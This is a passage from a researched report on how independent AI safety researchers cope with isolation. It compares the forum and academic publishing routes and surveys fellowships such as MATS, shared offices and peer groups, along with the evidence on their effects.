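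A case from explainable AI is in some ways more persuasive because the result is known. Researchers built tools to explain a model's decisions, assuming that explanations would help people work with it. When others tested this assumption on users, they found that explanations could make people trust the system too much and make worse decisions. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, worry that AI safety will repeat the mistake by building technical fixes for harms to people without studying the people.

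### What the forums' defenders say

Defenders of the forums start with the considerable faults of peer review. Reviewing a dense technical paper is hard and unpaid, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly give the job to ChatGPT. ICML, another large machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. Adam Gleave, founder of the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen the important papers online before they appear at a conference.

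One commenter on *Publish or perish*, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on LessWrong, thought its system far better than a journal's because everyone can read and answer the comments on a post, whereas experts discuss journal articles in private. Another commenter estimated that for some projects, publishing the results at a machine learning conference would halve the amount of research done, or worse if it changed which questions people chose. This commenter wanted climate modellers to spend most of their time improving climate models, using their own jargon, and expected a few people who enjoy explaining things to spread the ideas.

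The best answer to this came from a commenter who pointed out that most of the benefit of publishing goes to other people, so authors who consider only what they themselves gain and lose will publish too little. The commenter also thought forum writers could easily believe they were making progress on work that reviewers would quickly reject as duplicate or half thought out. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* goes further and calls peer review at prestigious venues the best institution anyone has invented for finding the truth together. It mainly argues that people should defer to society's conventional wisdom unless someone has a decisive case against it. That argument is unlikely to persuade readers who have waited months for a careless review.

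Academics share the blame for the separation, because most dismissed the subject for years. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics were as wary as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them. But Krueger has pointed out that LessWrong's more confident claims about how AI systems will reason have led some established researchers to dismiss its users as knowing too little to see their own ignorance.

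Some readers who commented on the Transformer article thought its criticism was several years out of date. One wrote that most participants in MATS, a well-known mentoring programme for safety researchers, now publish at a major conference. The same reader said the UK's AI Security Institute had tried to attract academics with a conference and a £15 million grant round, which drew about twice as many projects worth funding as it could afford. These anonymous claims are unsourced, but they are consistent with the growing interest in safety at universities.

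One safety researcher said they had reached far more neuroscientists through blog posts and conversation than they could have through papers. When the researcher read one academic's paper closely, the academic said they might be the first person to do so apart from collaborators and referees. Another commenter replied that the researcher was unusually proactive and had a doctorate, and that early-career people without a visible record would struggle to be taken seriously.

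Independent researchers can use both the forums and academia. They can post a draft on a forum for quick comments, then turn the one or two results that outsiders could use into proper papers. One commenter suggested posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal for the reviews, and only then deciding whether to finish the process. This would get an isolated author some expert criticism, although the unpaid reviewers might resent it.

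### Critics who also feel shut out

Some people outside risk research also feel that mainstream AI research ignores them. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, interviewed 75 people in technology, including researchers, developers and activists. AI ethics work that relied on automation and numbers had won some acceptance, but work that relied on people's own experience of harm had more difficulty gaining it.

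Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* introduces a journal issue whose editors make the stronger complaint that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science publications. They add that authors can't discuss the power to set those limits there either. The issue includes Ahmed and colleagues' study of the AI safety community, so some of the harshest critics of AI safety's separate institutions have also published outside computer science's usual venues.

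Bo and colleagues heard similar frustrations from people with university posts. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. One doctoral student had an adviser who cared only about improving benchmark scores. The student planned to slip the topics that mattered into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. Another, a woman in a theoretical group, avoided studies with human participants because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

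None of the 17 interviewees was an independent researcher, but their accounts suggest that having a supervisor doesn't guarantee intellectual company. They also suggest that independent researchers have at least one advantage over these students, the freedom to choose a method.

Cost limits much of that freedom. One interviewee put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of how people work with AI that would have cost about $300,000. Interviewees at non-profits and companies also lacked a formal ethics board to approve research on people, and someone working alone probably does too. So many independent researchers will end up using the same technical methods as everybody else.

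### Attempts to carry ideas across

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presenting the standard arguments for existential risk and asking what they thought. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material with little philosophy, written by other machine learning researchers. Field later used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 interview transcripts and turned them into survey statements, such as the claim that people could simply switch off an AI system that behaved badly.

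Field's reading experiment offers some support for Gates's finding about authors. Respondents reacted best to the excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, though it didn't change their minds much more than the other texts did. An independent researcher without Russell's reputation can still write in the style that Gates's interviewees preferred.

Other people have tried moving good forum posts onto arXiv, where academics can find and cite them. Supporters say this can take less than an hour for posts that already look like papers, but other posts take longer, and many authors now need an endorsement first. Neel Nanda's detailed study of how a small neural network learns arithmetic began as a LessWrong post, and arXiv rejected it twice in 2022, the second time after careful reformatting.

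David Manheim had better results with a post about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim for it. He and his co-authors spent roughly another 100 hours extending the post into a paper, which had more than 50 citations by 2022. Much of that time went into new material and references to earlier work, which outside readers would need anyway. Because 100 hours is two or three weeks of full-time work, turning a post into a paper makes sense for an independent researcher only if people outside the forums could build on the result.

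The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) brings AI safety and AI ethics researchers together at an annual conference. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their survey participants through it. Of the 93 people they surveyed, 77 identified with more than one research area, but technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than the others did.

Interviewees liked the idea of the conference more than the result. One said that safety groups had "money and presence", and another that the attempts to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller had noticed that its call for papers still put safety and ethics into separate tracks. They suggest joint tracks, reviewers from both fields, and workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. People can attend the same conference without ever hearing each other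 speak, so requiring them to produce something together might achieve more than another shared venue.

Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, is a field outside AI that went through a similar struggle. Bo and colleagues describe how it grew out of computer science and engineering and at first relied on their quantitative methods. Later researchers brought in ideas from psychology and philosophy, along with interviews and close observation. The field accepted this work only after deliberate campaigning, and reviewers still sometimes misunderstand or sideline it. The field did broaden, but one good paper from a newcomer with an unfamiliar method is unlikely to change its standards.

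Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose starting with shared problems and setting aside for now whether the communities or their philosophies can be reconciled. The largest of these problems is what a test of an AI system can establish. Ethics researchers have complained that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool for detecting whether a model represents a statement as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a "not". These are versions of the same problem, and the two groups could work on it without agreeing about extinction risk.

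Another opening for joint work is safeguards that interfere with one another. For example, methods for reducing toxic language can make a model treat marginalised groups worse. A third opening is the behaviour of many AI systems acting together, which only six of the 163 papers discussed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also suggest joint work on who should control openly released models and on public oversight of companies that are racing one another.

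Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify possible collaborations but haven't yet tested whether working on shared problems brings people closer. Some of this work would suit someone working alone. Comparing what two fields already know about flawed benchmarks, for example, requires time and a willingness to read unfamiliar papers, but no laboratory. The researcher would still want one person from each field to check the draft, and would probably have to write to strangers to find them.

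## Mentoring and fellowship programmes

In Kagoshima, rmoehn spent four years looking for an AI safety employer and for people who could tell him whether his research was good. A mentored programme puts a newcomer in regular contact with such people from the first week. Most are fellowships, which are fixed-term and usually paid periods of research or training. Participants seem to get the mentors and collaborators they lacked, but nobody has properly tested whether they would have found them anyway, and many finish without a steady job.

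### Twelve weeks at MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is a non-profit that pairs mostly early-career researchers with established mentors. By August 2026, 631 people had completed its programme. It publishes more about its results than most similar programmes. The next group starts on January 19, 2027, in Berkeley and London. MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month, covers their housing, meals and travel, and gives those on technical projects up to $16,000 a month for computing.

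Applicants to MATS first submit written answers and the names of two referees, and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to run experiments on AI models then take one or two further tests, including a coding assessment that lasts three to five hours. Applicants who pass this stage apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors often interview applicants or set them more work before ranking them. MATS combines these rankings with the applicants' own preferences to decide who gets an offer.

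Once the programme starts, fellows develop a research direction with their mentor and work more independently over time. Each fellow has a research manager, who helps keep the project moving. According to MATS, the median mentor in the winter 2023–24 programme reported getting 10% more done because of the research managers and valued their help at $3,000. This help is important because mentors are scarce and MATS doesn't pay them.

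About two weeks after the main programme ends, fellows can start a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. More than 80% of those who apply get one, and the stipend rises to $7,680 a month. A fellow who does well can therefore get more than a year of pay and mentoring, about twice as long as a typical personal grant. MATS reported that 75% of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension published a paper, a forum post or code, and that conferences accepted more than half of those results.

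### 2,200 applicants for 120 places

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and roughly 120, or about 5.5%, received offers. An AI model did the early screening and scoring, and mentors chose from the remaining 600 or so applicants. These figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's own data. In early 2024, Ryan Kidd, who now runs MATS, put the acceptance rate at about 15%. Another fellowship estimated its own rate at 3.5% in *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* and described rates below 5% as very common.

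Picking the best 120 from so many applicants is hard. In three past cohorts, the information in fellows' applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterwards. The test may still be useful, because mentors rated only admitted fellows, most of whom presumably scored well. But these results suggest that many people who narrowly missed a place would have done about as well as some who got one.

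The process may also favour people who are already connected. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation predicted selection more strongly than any other kind of reference. Applicants with such references may have been better, but the references added little to predictions of how fellows would perform once the analysis accounted for other information. Someone who has worked alone in a city with no AI safety organisations will struggle to get such a reference, however good their research is.

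*Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. These returning applicants did better than newcomers, mostly because a larger share of them passed the early stages. MATS says that a past rejection doesn't count against anyone.

### Remote teams, summer schools and one-to-one mentoring

AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, costs much less per person and accepts people with jobs. Participants join small online teams and work part-time on a project proposed by a research lead. In early 2024, 130 people were working on 26 projects, on subjects from the theory of agents to copyright lawsuits. The camp was nearly out of money at the time, and its organisers warned that the round might be the last. It continued, and a projection from April 2026 included it among that year's programmes.

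The camp's organisers proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, or $600 to $3,000 for each of about 100 participants. The stipend alone for a 12-week MATS fellowship is about $19,000. The camp saves money by not needing famous mentors. One organiser said it has lower requirements for research leads than MATS has for mentors, so it can take on many more of them, though some are still learning to lead. This is a sensible response to the shortage of mentors, but a participant could spend months with a lead who knows only slightly more than they do.

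SPAR also runs remote, part-time projects, but its participants have mentors and do not normally receive a stipend. It took around 300 people in one round in 2025, about three times as many as MATS. Kairos, the non-profit that runs SPAR, calls it the largest research training programme in the field. Kairos also says it has favoured programmes that can add participants at little cost. SPAR was still recruiting in August 2026.

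ERA, in Cambridge, initially covered existential risk generally, and in 2023 it ran an eight-week summer fellowship for junior researchers interested in the field. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* now highlights people working on risks from advanced AI. One of them called the fellowship a turning point and has since worked at a governance institute and at Microsoft. Such stories show what some fellows went on to do, but not how common those outcomes are. When ERA published an earlier set, it said they were not meant as proof of impact.

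Researchers who study other catastrophes have fewer programmes. MATS added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026, but the track concentrates on biological risks that AI could create or worsen. Pivotal Research's nine-week fellowship in London pays £6,000 to £8,000 and has mentors from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio as well as many from AI safety. Someone who studies food supplies after a nuclear war would probably have to look outside these programmes for a mentor.

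One-to-one schemes are the simplest design. Magnify Mentoring, which at first served women and non-binary people in effective altruism, and AI Safety Mentors and Mentees, which began in 2022, both match a newcomer with a more experienced person for regular conversations. Neither offers a stipend or a cohort, so they mainly require the mentor's time. Mentoring can also reassure funders, as Adam Shimi's weekly hour of mentoring did. One-to-one schemes suit people who already have an income and a project, but don't introduce them to a group of peers.

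### How much difference the programmes make

The best direct evidence on isolation comes from the fellows in MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, who reported what was holding back their careers. Lack of mentorship and lack of collaborators were among the obstacles that shrank most during the programme. Funding became a bigger obstacle over the same period, and at the end more than 60% said their publication record was holding them back.

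MATS reports that 75% of those who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. An earlier figure, for a smaller group of alumni, was about 80%. The small drop probably means little. Both figures are hard to interpret without knowing what similar people did without MATS, because the programme accepts one applicant in 18 and so picks people who were already likely to succeed.

Arb Research tried harder to separate the two in its 2024 *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. It tracked 101 people who had attended three online camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb judged that 8 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp. It estimated that 5% to 10% of participants become safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly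 $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

That estimate is more cautious than most in the field, but it still relies on guesses about what each person would have done without the camp. Applicants are already interested in AI safety, so some of the 8 might have published anyway. The organisers commissioned the report, and two of Arb Research's directors had attended the camp. Only 24 people, about a tenth of all past participants, answered the accompanying survey. The median respondent had been in touch with five people from the camp since it ended, and those contacts may matter more to an independent researcher than another publication.

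*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes by an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of them, argues that a field spending this much on training without knowing whether it works is "moving blind". It argues that researchers could check cheaply by comparing past applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. If, to use made-up numbers, 75 of 100 people in the first group later worked in AI safety, compared with 60 of 100 in the second, the programme could claim credit for about 15 of the 75.

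MATS could probably make this comparison now. It had about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026, and because selection is noisy, they should be similar to the weakest of those who got offers. The comparison would need several rounds, because one would be too small to detect a modest effect reliably. It would also provide little information about the strongest fellows, who may account for much of a programme's value. Some people on the waiting list would go to other fellowships, so the result would partly measure how much better MATS is than those programmes.

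Kidd agrees that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be better than an internal one. But he has pointed out that the programmes ultimately aim to reduce existential risk, which nobody can observe in the short term, and that substitutes such as jobs and papers can mislead. He thinks evaluators would need deep knowledge of AI safety strategy, and people with that knowledge are hard to hire. These are fair objections to measuring a programme's total value, but they are much weaker when applied to measuring isolation. Anyone could ask both groups, a year later, how many people had read their last draft and whether they had someone to call when stuck.

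Kidd also thinks that without MATS, a junior researcher would realistically get a grant, move to a research hub and hope a mentor answers their emails. If he is right, the benefit to people who would otherwise work alone could be large. Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote the cautious guide to independent research, has said that Apollo Research "almost certainly would not have happened" without MATS. He is well placed to judge this, but founders of successful organisations are not typical alumni.

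Research on ordinary science gives some reason to think that a good mentor makes a lasting difference. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) uses records of nearly 40,000 scientists to compare students of mentors who later won major prizes with students of mentors whose records were similar before the prizes. The future prizewinners' students were two to four times as likely to reach the top of their fields. They did best when they studied topics of their own and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor.

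The last finding suggests that people who want to stay independent can learn from a mentor without adopting the mentor's agenda. But most of these relationships presumably lasted for years, and future prizewinners may have attracted better students in ways the records didn't capture. A 12-week fellowship may have a much smaller effect.

### What happens when the programme ends

Fellows can lose their mentor, income and daily company in the same week. In the EA Forum discussion of Greenberg's survey, Zsolt Kelly-Bene argued that many then move to another temporary position, and quoted several figures that are real, though some need explaining.

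Kelly-Bene's first figure was that 21.5% of 647 fellowship alumni had done another such fellowship. It comes from *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, whose author went through LinkedIn profiles from nine programmes by hand. The total combines fellowships before and after the one in question, and only the second kind suggests that people are stuck. These are the results for the five largest groups:

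| Programme | Profiles | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

About one in nine fellows went on to another fellowship, and among those from ERA it was one in five. The true rates are probably higher, because some of the 647 were still in their programme and hadn't had time to start another, and people often leave less prestigious fellowships off their profiles. A second fellowship needn't be a bad sign. One reader compared it to a student doing internships at several companies. Another wondered how many people return mainly for the money and would be better served by a grant.

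The second figure was that 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for independent research funding straight after the programme. Kelly-Bene traced it to a comment by Kidd under Arb Research's report. It describes the programme's early years, when fellows usually needed an outside grant to stay on for the extension. Many of the 63% were therefore probably trying to remain at MATS, not setting off alone. (A separate 63%, which utilistrutil (2024), in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, reported, is the share who met research collaborators through the programme.)

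The clearest evidence of what fellows do afterwards is a follow-up of the spring 2024 MATS extension. Five months later, 61% of respondents were working full-time on AI safety and 33% were doing independent research. By Kelly-Bene's account, only 18 people responded, so the 33% is six people. Still, those six were working independently after receiving the most support MATS then offered.

Competition for jobs is likely to increase. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared workplace in Berkeley, expected research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Their estimate, in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, covers 20 programmes and is partly extrapolated from data ending in late 2024. It includes part-time places, and one person can take more than one place. Kidd has put the whole field at the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff, so even half the estimated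 number of newcomers a year would be a lot for it to absorb. OpenAI added more places in September 2026, when it began a five-month pilot fellowship for outside researchers.

Kairos and Constellation also report that a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while openings to run programmes or organisations may attract five at most. An independent researcher who mainly wants colleagues might find them sooner by taking one of those jobs, though it would mean doing much less research.

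Programmes probably end some parts of isolation and only postpone others. Contacts can last, but the regular feedback usually stops because a former mentor has new fellows to look after. One person who commented on Arb Research's report had left a job, spent four months on an AI Safety Camp project, met more people through the mentors' online group and then attended two rounds of MATS. They had since been doing independent research for about a year and had funding for another eight and a half months. Their income was hardly more secure than rmoehn's, but they knew many more people who could read a draft.

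MATS is trying to fill part of this gap with a residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers who want to pursue their own agendas. Starting in early 2027, it will take up to 30 people a year and help each of them with the transition afterwards. This should suit long-term independent researchers better than a second beginners' fellowship, but it will reach very few of them.

### People who can't get a place

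Many applicants are good enough to be admitted, but there are too few mentors. MATS has roughly 100 mentors for 120 fellows, and Kidd has written that many of its rejected applicants are proficient researchers or engineers with no better option. A student rejected by Harvard can go to another good university, but Kidd doubts that AI safety has a similar second tier. The best choice for many rejected applicants may be a doctorate or an ordinary technology job, which can feel deeply unsatisfying to someone who expects powerful AI soon.

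Repeated rejection can also be isolating. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* describes its author's six months of "floundering" while applying for one fellowship after another. A commenter suggested taking an introductory course first and treating applications to the most competitive programmes as little more than a check. Rejection from a programme that accepts 5% of applicants is weak evidence of whether someone can do useful research.

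Others can't take a place for practical reasons, such as visa problems. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* treats people who miss out because of bureaucracy or logistics as a separate group, since their problem has nothing to do with talent. MATS helps fellows get an American J-1 visa but can't guarantee one. It allows remote participation only in exceptional cases, so most fellows have to spend three months in Berkeley or London. Its new residency is more flexible. Residents are asked to spend at least a third of their time in a MATS office, and one track is open to people delayed by visa or hiring problems.

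Age can be a barrier even in programmes with no age limit. MATS welcomes people at all career stages, but 40% of respondents to its 2024 alumni survey had only a bachelor's degree when they took part. A 45-year-old epidemiologist with two children may not be able to move for 12 weeks, and may not want to share a house with people half her age. SPAR, AI Safety Camp or a fortnightly call with a mentor would be easier for her to manage, though they offer less company.

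Some people don't know that such help exists. AI Safety Support, an organisation that advised newcomers, surveyed people interested in the field in early 2021. A former staff member later recalled, in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, that a substantial share of respondents had asked for something that was already available. She couldn't remember the number, but thought it was between 20% and 70%. There are many more programmes now, so newcomers have more options but also more to find out about. Telling every rejected applicant about two or three suitable alternatives would take almost no effort.

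## Shared offices, residencies and peer groups

Shared offices, residencies and peer groups can provide company for longer than most fellowships do, and they let people choose their own research. Many users say they work better there and meet collaborators, but most of the evidence is testimonials. The offices with the most experienced researchers usually admit only people with a record of good work, so the most isolated people may have the most trouble getting in.

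### A former hotel in Blackpool

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR), in Blackpool in north-west England, is probably the easiest of these places to get into. Greg Colbourn founded it in 2018 as the EA Hotel, and it is now a charity. It has hosted hundreds of people. Residents get a free or subsidised room, meals, cleaning and a modest stipend while they study, do research or start a project. Much of their work is on AI safety, but the charity also accepts work on other catastrophic risks, which makes it one of the few options for someone who studies, say, famine after a nuclear war.

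CEEALAR has put the total cost at under £1,100 per person a month. A community manager or trustee can approve stays of up to 30 days. For longer stays, promising applicants have a video interview, and a committee estimates how much good their work would do compared with giving the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. Matching GiveDirectly is enough when there are plenty of empty rooms, but the standard rises as the building fills.

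CEEALAR reported that it had 66 grantees by late 2025, 36% more than the year before, and that residents were 106% more productive than they would otherwise have been. It didn't explain how it measured the increase in productivity. Presumably it asked the residents, who would have had to guess how much they would have done at home, and who may have answered favourably because the charity was housing and feeding them.

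Individual cases are easier to check. The organisers of a British AI safety bootcamp met at the hotel and ran the course with its support. One of them later co-founded ML4Good, which won an 18-month grant to run 18 more bootcamps. Another former resident, who used to edit videos for online business courses, now hosts a French-language podcast on AI safety. Both projects came about partly because the residents had time and company, though neither is conventional research.

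In late 2025 the charity had about four months' money left and a 19th-century roof at risk of collapse. Its stated 2026 budget of £270,000 is consistent with about 20 residents at £1,100 a month, but it put its funding gap at £330,000. It planned to add a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people. It also planned to follow up residents 6, 12 and 24 months after they leave, which would be more informative than the productivity figure.

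Some supporters disliked the idea of a fellowship. One argued that AI safety already has plenty of fellowships but lacks a place where people can work "without constantly performing for funders". The staff replied that open-ended stays would continue. They added that some residents drift without structure and that funders find it hard to assess free housing for self-directed people.

Residents now face some assessment. First stays are short, extensions require evidence of progress, and staff see every day how residents work and cope with setbacks. This is a bit like having a boss, but it also means somebody may notice when a resident is stuck.

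### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related subjects. More than 100 people had roughly permanent access, and 500 to 600 used the office in total. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month, or around $1,100 for each regular member. CEEALAR spends only a few hundred dollars more a month on each resident, including accommodation.

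The office closed in March 2023 because Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, had lost confidence in the community it served. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, had collapsed in a fraud a few months earlier. Habryka also believed that people worried about AI had helped to start the companies that were racing to build it. If the community might be doing harm, supporting it with an office could add to that harm.

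His colleague Ben Pace criticized the office itself. He thought members had done little to help one another develop, with a few exceptions, such as a series of mathematics talks. He also thought few new projects had come from people who met there, as most collaborators already had a long history together. He was relying on impressions rather than a count, and when he interviewed 16 users before the closure, he learned of benefits he hadn't known about. His criticism is still a useful warning, because he had good reason to want the office to succeed.

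The two men had also been uneasy about whom they let in. Pace wrote that good standing in the community, such as a major grant or widely read research, had come to dominate his choices. Habryka had felt strong pressure to keep out "interesting but socially slightly awkward people", and thought that giving in to it was probably a terrible mistake. A newcomer who has worked alone for two years may well be out of practice at making a good impression.

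Lightcone now runs Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue that mostly hosts events and programmes and charges for them. In early 2025, Habryka said Lighthaven had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff. Pace had imagined a busy calendar of events with a small office attached for independent alignment researchers. Lighthaven resembles that plan, but it has room for far fewer independent researchers than the old office did.

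### Offices in Berkeley and London

FAR.AI had been based at the Lightcone Offices, and opened its own shared office in Berkeley in the month they closed. *Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety coworking space* reported about 30 members after six months, mostly from four organisations, and invited "perhaps a handful" of independent members to join. A later job advert gave the number of users as over 40. According to FAR.AI's *Programs* page, visitors can use the office free for up to four weeks, and longer memberships are priced to cover running costs. Visitors from elsewhere still have to pay for accommodation in Berkeley. Members get a desk, lunch and dinner, and regular seminars.

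Constellation, also in Berkeley, is much larger. More than 200 people from dozens of organisations use it each week, according to its 2026 job advert for a *Program Coordinator (UX)*. The coordinator will help judge membership applications on fit and "theory of change", an account of how the applicant's work would lead to a good result.

Independent researchers are most likely to get into Constellation through its *Visiting Fellowship*, which lasts three to six months and has no mentor or compulsory activities. It covers housing, travel and meals but pays no stipend, though Constellation may help people who can't afford to go without one. Visitors must already work full-time on AI safety or something close to it, so people who do research in the evenings after another job aren't eligible. They can stay for at most six months in any two years. Constellation takes a new group each quarter,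 and applications for autumn 2026 have closed.

Constellation has published praise from its users but no measurements of the difference it makes. It says many researchers report that collaborating there improved their work or even changed its direction. These collaborations can begin, it says, when someone mentions a project over lunch and another person has an idea or offers to help. Lionel Levine, a mathematics professor at Cornell, told Constellation he had always wanted to belong to a team of very clever people giving their all to something meaningful, and had found that nowhere else. So a university department doesn't always provide the company that independent researchers imagine they are missing.

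The London Initiative for Safe AI opened in September 2023. In *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues describe a building shared by small organisations such as Apollo Research, training programmes, employees of distant institutions and some independent researchers with grants. They wanted people there to be able to get help installing software, or ten minutes of criticism of a new idea. Their residents had gone on to jobs at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI safety institute.

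LISA's *Hot desk* page lists an unreserved desk at £30 a day or £450 a month. Weekday lunches and dinners cost another £340 a month. A year of both would cost £9,480 (about $12,500), nearly a third of the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant. LISA may reduce its prices for people who can't pay. LISA's *Membership overview* describes a visiting membership for individuals, which includes access to the shared areas, an online chat and bookable desks. Organisations can reserve fixed desks and private offices for their staff.

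Fox and colleagues believed that researchers are less productive alone, and concluded that support should go mostly to people who already have mentors or collaborators, or whose record is exceptional enough that they will work well with new ones. LISA would mainly accept residents who had done good safety research or had a convincing reference. This makes sense for an office with limited space, since one unsuitable member can distract many others. But, as with fellowships, people may need a place to build the record required to get one.

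The evidence for LISA's results also consists of testimonials. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Henry Sleight reported that MATS fellows in the office had become more productive, that many had found collaborators among its members, and that one had taken a job with a member organisation. These fellows already had mentors and a stipend, so an independent researcher might gain more from the office, or might not be admitted. LISA was still active in March 2026, when it appointed a new trustee.

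Arcadia, another London group with an office, has said most of its users come as individuals, either working independently or as their organisation's only representative. Mox, in San Francisco, runs a guest programme for people in AI safety through partner organisations. People who don't belong to an organisation can't use that programme, although visitors from out of town can write to ask.

### How much does meeting in person matter?

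A randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School provides better evidence than any of these offices that meeting people leads to collaboration. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned researchers interested in a grant competition to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Being in the same session raised the probability that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%.

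That is a 75% increase, but from a very low starting point. On these figures, a researcher who met 100 new people could expect to gain about 0.12 extra partners. Someone hoping to find a co-author at one mixer would probably be disappointed. The low rate also makes Pace's impression that few new projects came out of the Lightcone Offices less surprising.

An office could have a larger effect, since its members may eat together every day for months. The Harvard researchers also worked at one institution and could easily look each other up, while an independent researcher may not know that a suitable partner exists. But the Harvard researchers all had jobs and a specific grant to apply for. The experiment counted joint applications, which may not lead to good research. Its effect was larger for people in the same specialism, so an office may be more likely to connect similar researchers than,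 for example, a programmer and a famine specialist.

Lin, Frey and Wu (2023) compared the work of on-site and remote teams in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, using 20 million papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century. They called a paper disruptive if later papers tended to cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. About 28% of papers by teams in one place were disruptive, compared with 22% when team members were more than 600 km apart. Distant colleagues were also less likely to share in conceiving the idea and designing the study, and mostly worked together on later, more technical tasks.

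Teams choose whether to work remotely, so distance may not explain the whole difference. Some projects need a specialist who lives far away, and those projects may be less likely to overturn existing ideas. Much of the data also predates routine video calls. The study compares remote teams with on-site ones, but many independent researchers have no team, and for them a collaborator 2,000 km away is probably much better than none.

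The division of tasks may be the most useful finding for researchers with little money, who could spend a short visit on the early, conceptual part of a project and do the rest from home. For example, a researcher who lives in Lisbon could use four free weeks at FAR.Labs to argue about possible questions and draft a plan, then run the experiments at home with a weekly call.

### Groups without a building

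Many independent researchers can't manage even a short visit. The simplest substitute is online co-working, in which people join a video call, say what they plan to do, work in silence and report back at the end. This costs almost nothing and helps with loneliness and procrastination, but it helps less with the research because the other people on the call may know nothing about the subject and have their own work to do.

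Regular criticism takes more organising. An independent researcher in London, who had come close to getting jobs at local labs, complained on LessWrong that they had to be extremely proactive to get any feedback. They couldn't tell whether to pursue or drop an idea, and asked whether anyone nearby wanted to share a workspace and comment regularly on each other's work. Someone recommended a directory of AI safety communities that the researcher had never heard of. The invitation link for the London group didn't work, because such links expired after a month. One of the directory's team could quickly fix it, but a shyer person might have given up without mentioning the problem.

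Regional communities provide more continuity. EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary run activities to help people learn skills and move into full-time roles. They say most of their impact has come from helping a few very talented people into such roles, and from starting or contributing to international projects. That may be a good use of a small budget, but a group that measures itself by the jobs its members get could easily pay less attention to someone who wants to keep working independently in Budapest. It also loses some of its most capable members when they take jobs abroad.

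A small research team offers closer company. Dovetail, the five-person group that Alex Altair leads, is small enough for everyone to know what the others are doing. But choosing a bad colleague does far more damage to a team of five than to an office of 200. Members also give up some freedom to choose their questions, since they can't help one another much unless those questions overlap.

Members of a research collective choose their own agendas but share an affiliation. One example is the SoS Research Collective, whose launch the EA Forum lists among its posts on independent research. An affiliation can make an email to a busy expert look less like one from a random stranger. But it is weak evidence of quality unless the collective rejects some applicants, and it can't replace an arXiv endorsement. The peers may be more useful than the affiliation, since a fellow member might be able to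 provide that endorsement.

### Peer support and working groups

Rethink Wellbeing, a non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, runs groups in which peers work through cognitive behavioural therapy together. In August 2026 its operations lead said it planned to make AI safety one of its main priorities for a round in November. A grant from an effective altruism fund made the groups free. It was hard to reach people who weren't on the relevant forums or chat channels, who probably include many of the most isolated researchers.

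Earlier groups, drawn from effective altruism generally, had suggested that the programme could add four to eight hours of productive work a week. The operations lead did not detail how Rethink Wellbeing had measured this or mention a comparison group. People tend to join such programmes when they are struggling, and many would have recovered somewhat anyway. A fair test would offer places by lottery and ask all applicants, including those who missed out, the same questions a few months later.

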